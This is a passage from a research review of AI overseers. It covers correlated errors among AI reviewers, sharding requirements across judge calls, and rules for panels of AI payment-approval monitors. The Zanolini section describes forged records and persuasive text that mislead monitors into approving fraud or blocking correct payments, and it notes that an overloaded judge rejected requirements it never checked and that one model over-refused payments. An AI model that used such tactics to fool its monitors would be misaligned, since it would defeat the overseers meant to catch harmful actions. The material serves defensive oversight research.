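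The same paper found a benefit from dissimilarity between models in training. In weak-to-strong training, a small model that has learned a task labels examples, and a larger model learns from those labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, this training raised the larger model's accuracy from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the small model's 79.2%. The larger model improved most on tasks where the two had started out least alike, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Much of that correlation reflects how far ahead the small model started, and adjusting for this reduces it to −0.35. Still, the larger model seems to have picked up knowledge that only the small one had. Some questions that the small model got right were ones the larger model would have got wrong even after training on the true answers. After training on the small model's labels, the larger model answered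 42% of these correctly.

### Reviewers who list faults

A reviewer with no set question has to decide where to look, and different reviewers may look in different places. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) studied this by comparing referees' published reports on 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals with reviews by three AI models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro). The models could also open each paper's supplementary files and code. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 separate criticisms.

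To measure overlap, the researchers paired every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. An AI judge decided whether the two criticisms made the same objection to the same part of the paper, and the researchers measured and corrected for the judge's error rate. Criticisms from two AI reviewers matched in 21% of pairs, compared with 3% for two human reviewers.

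Part of this sevenfold difference comes from the length of the reviews. If two four-point reviews agree on everything, 4 of the 16 pairs of points match, or 25%, while for two identical nine-point reviews, 9 of 81 match, or 11%. The researchers limited the AI reviews to five points. These reviews averaged 4.2 points, while the human reviews averaged 8.8. After a rough adjustment for length, each AI point had about 0.9 counterparts in another AI review and each human point had about 0.3 in another human review, a threefold difference. The limit may also have pushed the AI reviewers towards the same few prominent problems.

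Nevertheless, 26% of the AI criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had raised. The scientists judged 82% of these to be correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that people had also made. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of a given human reviewer's points, about as many as another human did. Three AI reviewers together raised 46%, so the second and third added a good deal, but three independent reviewers who each raised 27% would have reached 61%.

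The scientists' comments suggest why AI reviewers might raise the same false alarms. They often objected that an AI reviewer had mistaken a field's normal practice for a flaw. One review faulted a particle physics paper for leaving out technical details that research groups at CERN, the European physics laboratory, ordinarily keep to themselves. Other reviews wrongly said that a paper lacked something it contained. If two AI reviewers share such a habit, their agreement can make a false alarm look like a real problem.

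### Does a second model find more faults in code?

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewers on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, each containing five planted errors. One review by Claude in a fresh session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%). Two reviews by Claude found 64 (42.7%).

GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer in that comparison, so the mixed pair's advantage may not come from using different models. GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in one review, as many as Claude found in two reviews combined. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 pieces of work where Song could make it, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding a third model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to the mixed pair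 raised the share of errors found only from 56.7% to 58.0%.

The two models also tended to miss the same errors. Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that Claude also found. Together they found 85, whereas independent reviewers with the same totals would have found about 96. The correlation between their misses was 0.31, not far below the average among Kohli's judges. GPT-5.4 added a lot mainly because Claude had missed nearly two-thirds of the errors.

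The headline figures also come from the most favourable runs. Across all the combinations Song tried, mixed pairs found between 44.7% and 56.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found between 30.0% and 42.7%. Claude's totals may also be too low, because the program that matched findings to errors searched for Korean keywords, and 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from another benchmark, mixed pairs did no better than two reviews by one model.

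In *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) reach the opposite conclusion from 150 code changes. They argue that a second model adds its own false alarms and finds hardly any new faults. They report that Claude Haiku 4.5, the best of their five models, found 29.3% of the faults alone, and that pooling its findings with those of Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced this to 22.6%.

These figures can't be a fair comparison, because pooling findings never removes a fault that one model has already found. The share of findings that were genuine also rose, from 49% to 63%, whereas extra false alarms would have lowered it. The most likely explanation is a difference in scoring. Kumar and colleagues first matched findings to faults by location and then asked an AI judge about the unclear cases, and the pooled scores may leave out the second step. Their breakdown by programming language, which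 also seems to leave it out, implies that Haiku alone found about 17% of faults and that 68% of its findings were genuine. Against that baseline, adding the second model raised the share of faults found to 23% and lowered the share of genuine findings to 63%. If this reconstruction from published totals is right, the second model helped.

The study gives better evidence of shared blind spots. On 19 of the 150 changes, none of the five models found anything. Four of the five caught none of the performance faults, such as code that queries a database far more often than necessary, and the fifth caught fewer than one in twenty.

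A second review can help even when it comes from the same model, because models are inconsistent. *SWR-Bench* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,000 real code changes, half of which contained faults (about 950 faults in total). One model, run five times, found only 27 of the faults in every run. When Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash model reviewed each change ten times and merged the results into one report, the share of faults it found rose from 13.9% to 30.4%.

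A single review by GPT-5, a stronger model, found 35.9% of the faults, more than the ten merged reviews did, though it scored slightly lower once false alarms were counted. But among Google's models, five merged reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly better overall than one by the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and cost about a third less.

All these results depend on a list of known faults, and such lists are often incomplete. In *AACR-Bench*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) began with 391 faults that human reviewers had pointed out in 200 code changes. They then had 80 software engineers check comments from six AI models, which added 1,114 genuine faults. If the list had included only the faults from human reviewers, all 1,114 would have counted as false alarms.

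### Why the code-review studies disagree

The four studies had different material, different definitions of a fault and different ways of combining reviews.

| Study | Work reviewed | What counted as a real fault | How reviews were combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song | 30 short programs and texts in Korean | Planted errors | Findings of two reviews pooled |
| Kumar and colleagues | 100 artificial code changes and 50 real ones | Planted errors, or lines altered by a real bug fix | Findings of two models pooled |
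| Zeng and colleagues | 1,000 real changes to Python projects | Changes that human reviewers had asked for | An AI model merged up to ten reviews |
| Zhang and colleagues | 200 real changes in ten programming languages | Human comments, plus AI findings that engineers confirmed | Findings of six models pooled, then checked by engineers |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the models' strength. When the second model is better than the first, a mixed pair will usually beat two reviews by the first, whether or not the models have different blind spots. A weak second model has the opposite effect. In Song's experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash alone scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. To isolate the gain from different blind spots, a study has to compare the mixed pair with two reviews by the stronger model.

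Reviewers describe the same fault in different words, so estimates of their overlap depend on how findings are matched. Song's program could credit a finding for naming the right line even if it described a different problem, which makes reviewers look more alike than they are. A program that relies on shared keywords can make them look less alike if it detects a fault in one review but misses the same fault in another. Zeng and colleagues avoided some of these errors by asking an AI model whether two descriptions meant the same thing, and its answers agreed well with those of human checkers. But their list contains only what human reviewers had asked for, so it penalises a second model for finding anything else, including the kind of fault that Zhang and colleagues' engineers confirmed.

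The remaining difference is in what the researchers measured. Recall is the share of real faults that reviewers find, and precision is the share of their findings that are real. Pooling two reviews can never lower recall, so a study that reports only recall cannot show that a second reviewer made things worse. Precision can fall, and how far depends on how freely each model comments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.2 found 47% of the faults when it saw only the code change and its description, but 7% of its comments were right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, working as an agent that could explore the whole project, found 10% of the faults, and 40% of its comments were right. Adding a reviewer that comments freely to one that comments sparingly would raise recall and lower precision even if the two models had identical blind spots.

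There is still some reason to think that different models find different errors. Song's Claude reviews did best on code, while all six set-ups using other developers' models did better than Claude on the tutorials. Two Claude reviews both found 52% of the errors that at least one of them found, compared with 46% for a Claude review and a GPT-5.4 review. But these differences are modest, and Song did not test whether they could be due to chance. In the one comparison of a mixed pair with two reviews by the stronger model, the mixed pair found 4 percentage points more of the errors, with a plausible range of 2 points fewer to 10 points more.

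## Should overseers divide the requirements or each check all of them?

Suppose the change to the online shop has 120 requirements and three overseers. Each overseer could check all 120, or each could take 40. If overseers judged each requirement equally well either way, checking the full list would catch more faults, because every requirement would get three checks instead of one. But an AI overseer returning 120 verdicts in one reply may judge each requirement less accurately than one returning 40. Dividing the list is worthwhile if it improves accuracy by more than the second and third checks would.

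In *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*, Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) measured how much dividing the requirements improves accuracy. Sharding means splitting an item's requirements into groups and giving each group to a separate overseer or model call (one request to a model and its reply). Each call still reads the whole item but returns fewer verdicts.

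### Four arrangements

The paper defines four arrangements. In the table below, K is the number of requirements, S is the number of calls in the panel, and B is the basic budget for one call, measured in tokens or tool uses.

| Arrangement | Calls | Verdicts per call | Budget per call | Total budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1 | K | B | B |
| One judge with the full budget | 1 | K | S × B | S × B |
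| Several judges, each checking everything | S | K | B | S × B |
| Sharding | S | K/S | B | S × B |

The second and fourth arrangements have the same model, evidence, total budget and budget per requirement. With 120 requirements and three calls, the only difference is that one judge returns 120 verdicts while each sharded call returns 40. If sharding does better, a larger budget can't be the reason.

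The match was looser in the main experiment. Each sharded call judged one requirement and could write up to 1,500 tokens, so 116 calls had a combined limit of 174,000 tokens. The judge with the full budget could write at most 8,000. The sharded calls had to return only a yes or no, so they probably used little of their limit, but each also reread the whole submission. A single judge with a much larger limit might have done better than the one tested.

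### The main result

The experiment used PaperBench, a test in which AI agents try to reproduce published research. Experts had graded the agents' submissions against long lists of yes-or-no requirements. The researchers measured each AI judge's agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance in the same way as the similarity formula from Goel and colleagues. Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If the judge and the experts each passed half the requirements, a kappa of 0.6 would mean that they agreed on 80% of them, and a kappa of 0.8 would mean 90%.

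These are the results for Claude Opus 4.8 on one submission, with one requirement per sharded call:

| Arrangement | 8 requirements | 16 | 32 | 64 | 116 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharding | 0.748 | 0.731 | 0.757 | 0.746 | 0.789 |
| One judge, full budget | 0.708 | 0.691 | 0.636 | 0.632 | 0.598 |
| One judge | 0.631 | 0.671 | 0.569 | 0.599 | 0.604 |

Sharding's lead over the judge with the full budget grew from 0.04 with 8 requirements to 0.19 with 116. Sharding also made up for a weaker model. On the 116 requirements, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.75 with sharding, while the stronger Opus 4.6 scored 0.68 as a single judge and 0.75 with the full budget.

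On a second submission, which had 174 requirements, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.165 with sharding, 0.046 as one judge and 0.025 with the full budget. Sharding helped there too, but agreement with the experts was very low even with it.

### Why long lists cause errors

Kappa doesn't distinguish misses from false alarms, and most of the overloaded judge's errors were false alarms. In a separate test, Akinwande and colleagues made Sonnet 4.6 report its evidence for each verdict and whether it had checked the requirement. When it judged all 116 requirements of the first submission at once, it passed 3% of the unmet ones and flagged 29% of the met ones. On two other submissions, it passed no unmet requirements but flagged 74% and 88% of the met ones, and it reported checking only 16% and 27% of the list. It seems to have rejected whatever it had not checked. Sharding therefore probably improved agreement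 mainly by reducing false alarms, which matters less to an organisation that mostly fears misses. However, the single judges passed more unmet requirements when someone deliberately presented the work misleadingly, and sharding reduced this problem in only some settings.

The paper explains the effect of long lists with a simple model. For a call with budget b that judges n requirements:

chance of catching an unmet requirement = ρ × g(b/n) × h(n)

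Here ρ is the chance that the evidence reveals the fault at all. The factor g rises with the budget per requirement, and h falls once n exceeds what the judge can handle. Giving one judge a larger budget raises g but leaves h low, while dividing the requirements among judges raises h.

Akinwande and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on lists of multiplications, some of them wrong. With a budget of 64 tokens per multiplication, it scored 0.82 when it checked 8 per call, 0.63 with 16 and 0.49 with 32. But when it was given a larger token budget and told to work through every multiplication in turn, it scored 1.00 even with 64 in one call. So a long list is not always a reason to divide the work, and better instructions may be enough.

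### Legal and clinical work

The legal test used documents that lawyers had graded against professional criteria. The judge read the full source contract each time, typically about 34,000 tokens. Opus 4.8's agreement with the lawyers fell from 0.672 with four requirements per call to 0.538 with twenty. Over 13 legal tasks, the model scored 0.612 as one judge, 0.628 as one judge with the full budget, and 0.655 when the requirements were sharded into groups of four. Sharding's lead over the full-budget judge is small, with a plausible range of 0.002 to 0.052.

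The clinical test used 22 standard questions about whether a medical trial's methods could have biased its results. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, scored 0.340 when one judge answered all the questions, with or without the full budget, and 0.416 with one question per call. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 showed no clear gain from dividing the questions at any group size. In a further comparison, Opus 4.8 scored 0.053 lower with the questions in groups of four than as one judge with the full budget. Apparently, only Haiku had too many questions to handle at once.

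### Duplicated judges

The third arrangement, in which several judges each check everything, is the obvious alternative to sharding. The paper defines it but reports no result for it. The closest evidence comes from combining sharding with repeated checks. On one PaperBench submission, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.561 as a single judge and 0.738 with sharding in groups of four. Having several calls judge each group and taking the majority decision raised the score only slightly further, to 0.750.

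Repetition might have helped more without division, which had already removed some of the errors that repetition could have corrected. The repeated calls also used the same model, so they are weak evidence about a panel of different models. Akinwande and colleagues did better by giving the calls different jobs. One looked for reasons to pass each requirement, another looked for reasons to reject it, and a third settled their disagreements. This scored 0.779 but cost about twice as much for each disputed requirement.

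### When division adds little

Division didn't help when each requirement was easy to check by itself. In one test, Opus 4.8 rated how likely each of 64 separate code changes was to be faulty. It rated a faulty change above a sound one 81% of the time as one judge with the full budget, and 76% of the time when the changes were divided among four calls. Division also made little difference when judges checked simple statements about people against Wikipedia articles, whether a call contained 10 statements or 30.

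For lists of moderate length, having a single judge give a more structured reply can work as well as sharding. Akinwande and colleagues had the judge fill in a table with a supporting quotation and a verdict for each requirement. On the legal tasks, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.614 with the table and 0.611 with sharding. On PaperBench, Opus 4.8 did almost as well with the table as with sharding when there were 16 requirements, but scored 0.173 lower with the table when there were 116.

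Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested shorter lists, averaging between two and ten requirements per item. Three AI judges each gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of items, once with a separate call for each requirement and once with a single call for the whole list. There was no clear difference in accuracy in 23 of the 27 comparisons. Separate calls were more accurate in two of the remaining four, and the single call was more accurate in the other two.

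Separate calls cost more because each one has to read the item again. Checking a 34,000-token contract against 20 requirements in groups of four takes five readings, or 170,000 tokens. For short texts, Rao and Callison-Burch found that separate calls required 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because most of the money went on the judges' written reasoning and explanations.

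For long items, judging requirements in moderately large groups is usually better than judging one per call. Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.860 and read about 50,000 tokens when it judged one PaperBench submission in groups of 32 requirements, compared with 0.734 and more than 1.1 million tokens when it judged one requirement per call. The 0.860 may be partly luck, because in another run on the same submission Sonnet scored only 0.729 when it judged 32 requirements in a single call, which is the same task as judging one of these groups. The reduction in tokens is much more certain than the gain in accuracy. An organisation can choose its group size by testing a few options on items that experts have already graded.

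Grouping also affects individual verdicts. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared models' verdicts on medical conversations when they judged up to ten requirements together and when they judged each one alone. For Qwen3-32B, 89% of the verdicts were the same both ways, but only 36% of the conversations had no changed verdicts. Random variation can't explain this, because at least 98% of verdicts matched when a model repeated the same task. On a separate set of scientific answers, the verdicts shifted further as the list grew from two requirements to eight.

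These shifts are not always errors. The smallest Qwen model agreed with the reference judge, GPT-4.1, on 77% of verdicts when it judged requirements together and 73% when it judged them separately. The largest agreed slightly more often when it judged them separately, at 83% compared with 82%. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* suggests that related requirements can give a judge useful context, which is a reason to group them.

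### Separate duties for human reviewers

Dividing the requirements also lets each overseer use a method that suits the ones it checks. Mishra, Karthik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing*, gave 40 rules for making websites usable by disabled people to 40 AI agents, one rule each. Each agent had its own instructions and tools, such as pressing keys to find out whether a keyboard user could get stuck. The agents found 86% of the problems that experts had reported, while a model that judged the rules in a batch found 67%. The agents also raised somewhat more false alarms. The batch model could not press keys, so some of the agents' advantage came from their tools.

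Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, studied this question with human reviewers. They compared three ways for teams of three to find faults in specifications, the documents that state what a program must do. In two of them, all three reviewers had the same general duty, either with a shared checklist or without one. In the third, each reviewer followed a different step-by-step procedure, called a scenario. One looked for inconsistent data types, another for incorrect functions, and the third for missing or ambiguous functions.

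The 48 graduate students found 51% of the known faults with scenarios and 35% with the other methods. In *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers, who found 38% with scenarios and 21% without. That result is based on only four inspections with scenarios and eight without. Checklists were no better than having no checklist.

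In *A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques*, Lanubile and Visaggio (1997) independently repeated the study with the original materials and got partly different results, with no evidence that scenarios did better. They had difficulty applying the materials in a setting with a different culture and different skills, which may have contributed to the difference.

Even where scenarios worked, the experiments don't show that dividing the duties was the reason. The scenario reviewers had separate duties, but they also had detailed procedures that the other reviewers lacked. A fair test would have included a team whose members all followed the same detailed procedures.

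The results show that reviewers with narrow duties can notice faults outside those duties. Porter and Votta estimated that the scenarios covered only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. Yet student teams with scenarios found an average of 57% of all known faults in one specification, and one team found 74%, so they must have found some faults that none of their scenarios covered.

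A related method, perspective-based reading, divides reviewers by point of view. One reviewer reads the specification as a tester and writes test cases, another reads it as a designer and sketches a design, and a third reads it as a user and works through typical tasks. Because all three read the same requirements, this saves less time than dividing the requirements among them, but they are more likely to notice problems that involve several requirements.

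### Faults that no overseer owns

The main objection to dividing requirements is that some problems fall outside every overseer's share. Suppose overseer A checks that a shop's program charges the right sales tax, and overseer B checks that it refunds the right price for returned goods. The program meets both requirements, but when a customer returns something, it refunds the tax at today's rate instead of the rate the customer paid. Neither overseer was responsible for checking tax on refunds.

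The sharding experiments can't show how often this happens, because Akinwande and colleagues divided requirements they describe as independent and self-contained, and they score each one separately. Other tests have similar rules. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires that the score for one criterion not depend on the others. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) also forbids two criteria from penalising the same error. These rules make sense for grading, where they prevent one error from being counted twice, but in oversight, catching the same fault twice only takes extra time.

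Sharding divides only the requirements, so each overseer still reads the whole program change and can catch a fault anywhere in the code that breaks one of its own requirements. This weakens the objection. Giving every overseer the full list might not solve the problem either. An overseer with all the requirements is more likely to notice that tax and refunds affect each other, but no requirement on the list covers tax on refunds.

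The remedy is to write down the important interactions as requirements and assign them to overseers. Suppose the shop's change has twelve requirements. A owns four about payments and tax, B owns four about orders and refunds, and C owns four about customer data and logs. Twelve requirements form 66 pairs, and in 48 of those the two requirements have different owners. Most of these pairs have nothing to do with each other, but the team identifies three interactions that matter:

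| Interaction | Checked by |
|---|---|
| A refund returns the tax that the customer originally paid | A and B |
| A failed payment leaves no card number in the log | A and C |
| Deleting a customer's data leaves past order totals correct | B and C |

Each overseer now makes six checks, for a total of 18. We assume an overseer misses 20% of unmet requirements and 40% of faulty interactions, which are harder to catch because each overseer knows only one side of the interaction well. We also assume overseers repeat one another's verdicts 40% of the time, as in the earlier examples, and never notice a fault they were not asked to look for.

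| Plan | Total checks | Unmet requirements caught | Faulty interactions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner per requirement | 12 | 80% | 0% |
| One owner per requirement, two per interaction | 18 | 80% | 74% |
| All three check every requirement | 36 | 92% | 0% |
| All three check every requirement and interaction | 45 | 92% | 80% |

With six extra checks, the team catches about three-quarters of the faulty interactions. Having everyone check everything takes another 27 checks and raises the two rates by only 12 and 6 percentage points. With one owner per interaction, the team would catch 60% of the faulty interactions, and adding second owners raises that by 14 points with three more checks. A second check of every requirement would take twelve checks and add about 10 points.

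The plan works only for interactions that somebody has thought of. A list of 120 requirements has 7,140 pairs, far too many to check individually. A team could start with requirements that use the same stored data, such as the tax and refund requirements, which both use the tax rate. It could also group related requirements so that one overseer checks them together. For the remaining interactions, the team could tell each overseer to report anything that looks wrong outside its own list, or have another overseer read the whole change without a list. Both options will produce some extra false alarms.

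## Should overseers read the same evidence?

Accountants faced this question long before anyone used AI to check payments. Before a US government agency pays for a purchase, its staff traditionally compare the order, the supplier's invoice, and a receiving report from the employee who took delivery. They check that the quantities and prices match, as explained in *Streamlining the Payment Process While Maintaining Effective Internal Control* (2000) by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. If a supplier delivers 80 chairs and bills for 100, three people could read the invoice without noticing anything wrong, but the receiving report would show that only 80 arrived.

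The comparison is useful because different people produce the documents. A clerk who could order the chairs, confirm their delivery and approve the invoice could put the same lie in all three documents. Accountants therefore separate these duties. AGA, an association of government accountants, advises that employees who confirm deliveries should not also do purchasing or handle payments. GAO's *Federal Internal Control Standards* recommend that different people authorize transactions, hold assets and keep accounts, but warn that this cannot fully prevent fraud, because two employees may collude.

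AI overseers rarely have this kind of separation. Suppose three AI judges check a payment by reading the same emailed invoice. An attacker who forges the email to change the supplier's bank account can mislead all three, so they protect the company no better than one judge would. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, reviewed published designs for AI overseers and found only one that gave overseers different sources of evidence.

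### Sets of overseers that fail together

Zanolini borrows a method from distributed computing, the study of systems made up of many computers, some of which may fail. The designer lists the sets of overseers that could all fail at once, such as all those who read the same email or all those built on the same model. The system carries out an action only if no single set on the list contains every overseer who approved it. If the list is complete, at least one approver was not fooled, so on a factual question the action is good.

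A rule is *safe* if it never lets a bad action through and *live* if it never blocks a good one. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a rule that blocks everything is safe and one that approves everything is live. It is hard to find a rule that is both while an attacker is misleading some of the overseers.

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes choosing panels by estimating the correlation between each pair of AI overseers. But, as Chen's example showed, pairwise correlations don't determine how often a whole panel fails. A list of sets addresses that directly, though it gives no protection against a set the designer left out.

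### A grid of models and sources

Suppose three families of AI models each read three sources, which makes nine overseers. An attacker can mislead one family, whatever it reads, and can also forge one source, which misleads every model that reads it. In this example, the attacker misleads family A and forges the invoice:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Family A** | fooled | fooled | fooled |
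| **Family B** | fooled | correct | correct |
| **Family C** | fooled | correct | correct |

The attack affects five of the nine overseers. If the payment is fraudulent, those five can approve it by majority vote. Requiring six approvals would stop the fraud, but the attacker could make the same five object to a correct payment, leaving only four to approve it.

Giving some overseers more votes than others doesn't help. The attacker can choose from nine combinations of one family and one source, and each overseer is fooled in five of them. The fooled overseers therefore hold five-ninths of the votes on average, so in at least one combination they hold five-ninths or more and the others hold four-ninths or less. A safe and live voting rule would have to refuse the larger total and accept the smaller one.

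The set-based rule can do this because it depends on which overseers approve. The five fooled overseers make up one family plus one source, which is a set on the list, so their approval is not enough. The other four are from families B and C, with one overseer in each family reading the vendor record and one reading the portal. One fooled family and one fooled source could not account for all four. For example, family B and the vendor record would account for three of them, but not for the family C overseer reading the portal. The four therefore cannot all be wrong, and the payment goes through.

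This works as long as no two sets on the list together contain every overseer. If the panel has only two families and an attack could compromise either one, those two sets together contain every overseer, and no rule could be both safe and live.

### Twelve small models

Zanolini tested whether real AI overseers fail in the way this grid shows. Pairing each of four small models (Llama, Ministral, Qwen and Gemma) with each of three sources made twelve overseers. The sources were the invoice email, the company's own vendor record and the supplier's web portal. Each overseer also read the user's request, the proposed payment and the proposing agent's written justification. The payments were fictional, and any one source was enough to check them. Some attacks aimed to get a fraudulent payment approved, and others to get a correct one blocked.

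Zanolini pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the criteria for success before collecting data. The pilot, with 2,200 items, failed its main test. Zanolini listed every set of overseers that an attack reliably fooled, and two of those sets together contained all twelve overseers. In theory, no rule could then be both safe and live, so Zanolini called off the larger study, as the pre-registered plan required.

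However, the sets on the list were of two kinds. The overseers who approved frauds were always the readers of one source. The sets fooled into blocking correct payments were much larger, with eight to ten overseers from several families and all three sources, because the misleading text was in the justification, which everyone read. Since these larger sets had not approved any frauds, Zanolini kept two lists, one for wrongly approved payments and one for wrongly blocked ones. A safe and live rule then exists if no set from the first list, combined with any set from the second, includes every overseer.

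Because this idea came from the pilot's results, Zanolini pre-registered a second study of 6,560 items with new payments and new attacks. Again, overseers fooled into approving the same fraud had nearly always read the same source; the exceptions made up 0.1% of the fraud items. This supports paying only if the approvers have read at least two sources between them.

| Rule | Frauds approved | Correct payments blocked |
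|---|---|---|
| Approvers read at least two sources | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Weighted vote (best counting rule) | 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Any 5 of 12 approve | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Majority (7 of 12) | 0% | 57.1% |
| All 12 approve | 0% | 99.3% |

Nearly all of the correct payments in this test were under attack, so a company would normally see fewer of them blocked. The difference between the rules is more informative than the totals. Four overseers read each source, so a simple vote must require at least five approvals to withstand a forgery. With that threshold, an attack that turns eight overseers against a correct payment blocks it. The two-source rule needs only two approvals, as long as they come from readers of different sources.

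The difference between 7.4% and 0.9% has a plausible range of 3.3 to 9.8 percentage points. In four other comparisons, each leaving out the attacks aimed at one model family, the difference shrank to between 3.6 and 5.3 points. The nine-overseer grid, which protects against a fooled family as well as a forged source, raised the share of correct payments blocked to 20.6%. The extra protection had almost no benefit here because no attack reliably fooled a whole family into approving frauds.

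Part of the result follows from the design, because a forged invoice could reach only the overseers who read the invoice. The experiment showed that misleading text in the justification, which reached all twelve overseers, almost never made them approve a fraud. Zanolini suggests that instructing the overseers to compare the payment with the evidence field by field may have helped. The attacks also came from a small model. Zanolini cites work by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, in which persuasive text did make overseers of coding agents let harmful actions pass. If persuasive text also worked on overseers of payments, those who read different sources could approve the same fraud.

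Pairs of overseers that read the same source tended to fail together under attack, with a rank correlation of 0.70. Failing together had almost no correlation with belonging to the same model family (0.01) or with making the same errors on payments that were not under attack (−0.11). The last figure may mean little because errors on those payments were rare, but a company that tests its overseers only on ordinary work could easily misjudge which ones an attacker can fool together.

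The justification was the only text by the agent that every overseer read. When Zanolini hid it from them, no model family blocked more than 6.7% of correct payments, whichever misleading text was used. Removing this shared evidence was therefore a very effective defence, and it had little downside here because the overseers could check the payment without the agent's explanation.

### The attack that no rule could withstand

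The second study also had a stricter test, which was whether some rule could be safe and live against every attack Zanolini had measured. The twelve overseers failed it because of one attack. The table shows which of them it fooled into blocking at least half of the correct payments:

| | Invoice | Vendor record | Supplier's portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama** | blocks | blocks | blocks |
| **Ministral** | blocks | blocks | blocks |
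| **Qwen** | approves | blocks | blocks |
| **Gemma** | approves | blocks | blocks |

The two remaining approvers had both read the invoice. A forged invoice could lead the same two to approve a fraudulent payment. Since their approvals would look identical, any rule that allows the correct payment would also allow the fraudulent one. Zanolini reported this outcome as a negative result, having committed in advance to do so.

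The attack did less damage in practice than the theory allows, because it didn't fool all ten overseers on every payment. In a separate test, an attacker who used the most effective of the measured attacks against each rule could block 10% of correct payments under the two-source rule, 60% under the weighted vote and 100% under a majority vote.

Zanolini had also pre-registered a version with a thirteenth overseer, a fixed program that compared the payment with the vendor record and could not be persuaded by any text. Under the attack in the table, the program and the two invoice readers would approve the correct payment, so the approvers would have read two sources. With the program included, a safe and live rule existed for every attack in the second study. The two-source rule then blocked 0.6% of correct payments, compared with 5.8% for the best counting rule.

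An attacker can still mislead a fixed program by forging the record it reads. Someone who forged the vendor record and persuaded every AI model would leave this panel with no approvers for a correct payment. To withstand that attack, a company would need three fixed programs, each reading an independent record, so that two could still approve. In general, withstanding b forged records takes 2b + 1 such programs.

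Three such programs would need no AI models, and Zanolini concedes that they would be enough for this task if every source were a structured record. But an invoice email and a web page are unstructured, so finding the amount in them requires some reading. A fixed program also can't judge whether a message is appropriate, or whether a payment that matches every record is still suspicious.

### Stronger models

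Zanolini then gave 340 of the pilot's items to larger models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek-V3.2. This part was not pre-registered. Opus and Astra gave wrong verdicts when, and only when, the attacker had forged the record they were reading. Argon matched them on 1,019 of 1,020 verdicts. Stronger models apparently do no better against a convincing forgery when they have nothing to compare it with, so three of the best available models reading the same forged invoice would be no more likely to catch it than one.

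The models differed much more in how they responded to misleading text. Misleading text in the justification had no effect on Opus, Astra or Argon, but it made DeepSeek block 45% of the correct payments that the text targeted. A panel of three DeepSeek overseers, one for each source, blocked 34.5% of correct payments even under the best rule. The attacks were developed against the small models, so they may understate what a determined attacker could do to the others. Attacks written for Opus fooled it on none of 640 verdicts in one run and on 11 of 640 in another.

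In a six-overseer panel of Opus and Astra, neither the two-source rule nor a rule requiring any three approvals produced errors. Each source had only two readers, so any three approvers must have read at least two sources. Requiring all six to approve blocked 31% of correct payments, because an overseer who reads a forged record objects to a payment that doesn't match it.

Opus also refused 30% of correct payments when the invoice email contained a line that looked like a sign of tampering, while the other three models refused none. That caution may be reasonable, and it does little harm under the two-source rule because the readers of the vendor record and the portal can still approve the payment.

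### Which records count as separate?

Two records that look independent may have a common origin. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) counts sources as the number of parties an attacker would have to corrupt to affect every record of a fact. If the United Nations puts a company on its sanctions list and two countries copy the entry, the three entries count as one source, because corrupting the UN's list is enough to change all of them. If another country had sanctioned the company after its own investigation, there would be two sources.

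By this measure, few facts have several sources. Of 70,966 people, companies and other entities on sanctions lists, about 75% depended on a single authority and only 15% on three or more. These figures probably overstate the number of sources, because the researchers could not trace every case of copying. They also examined the evidence of where the code in 450 software packages came from. About 16% of the packages seemed to have three independent records, but none had three separate sources, because two of the records always came from GitHub, the website that hosts the code, and an attacker who took over the project's GitHub account could forge both.

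If one of two sources is forged, their disagreement reveals the forgery but not which source is genuine. With three sources, a monitor can identify the forged one because the two genuine ones agree. If a fact has only one source and an attacker might control it, no rule can verify the fact. Pandey and colleagues therefore check a supplier's bank account against a list of approved accounts that they assume the attacker cannot alter.

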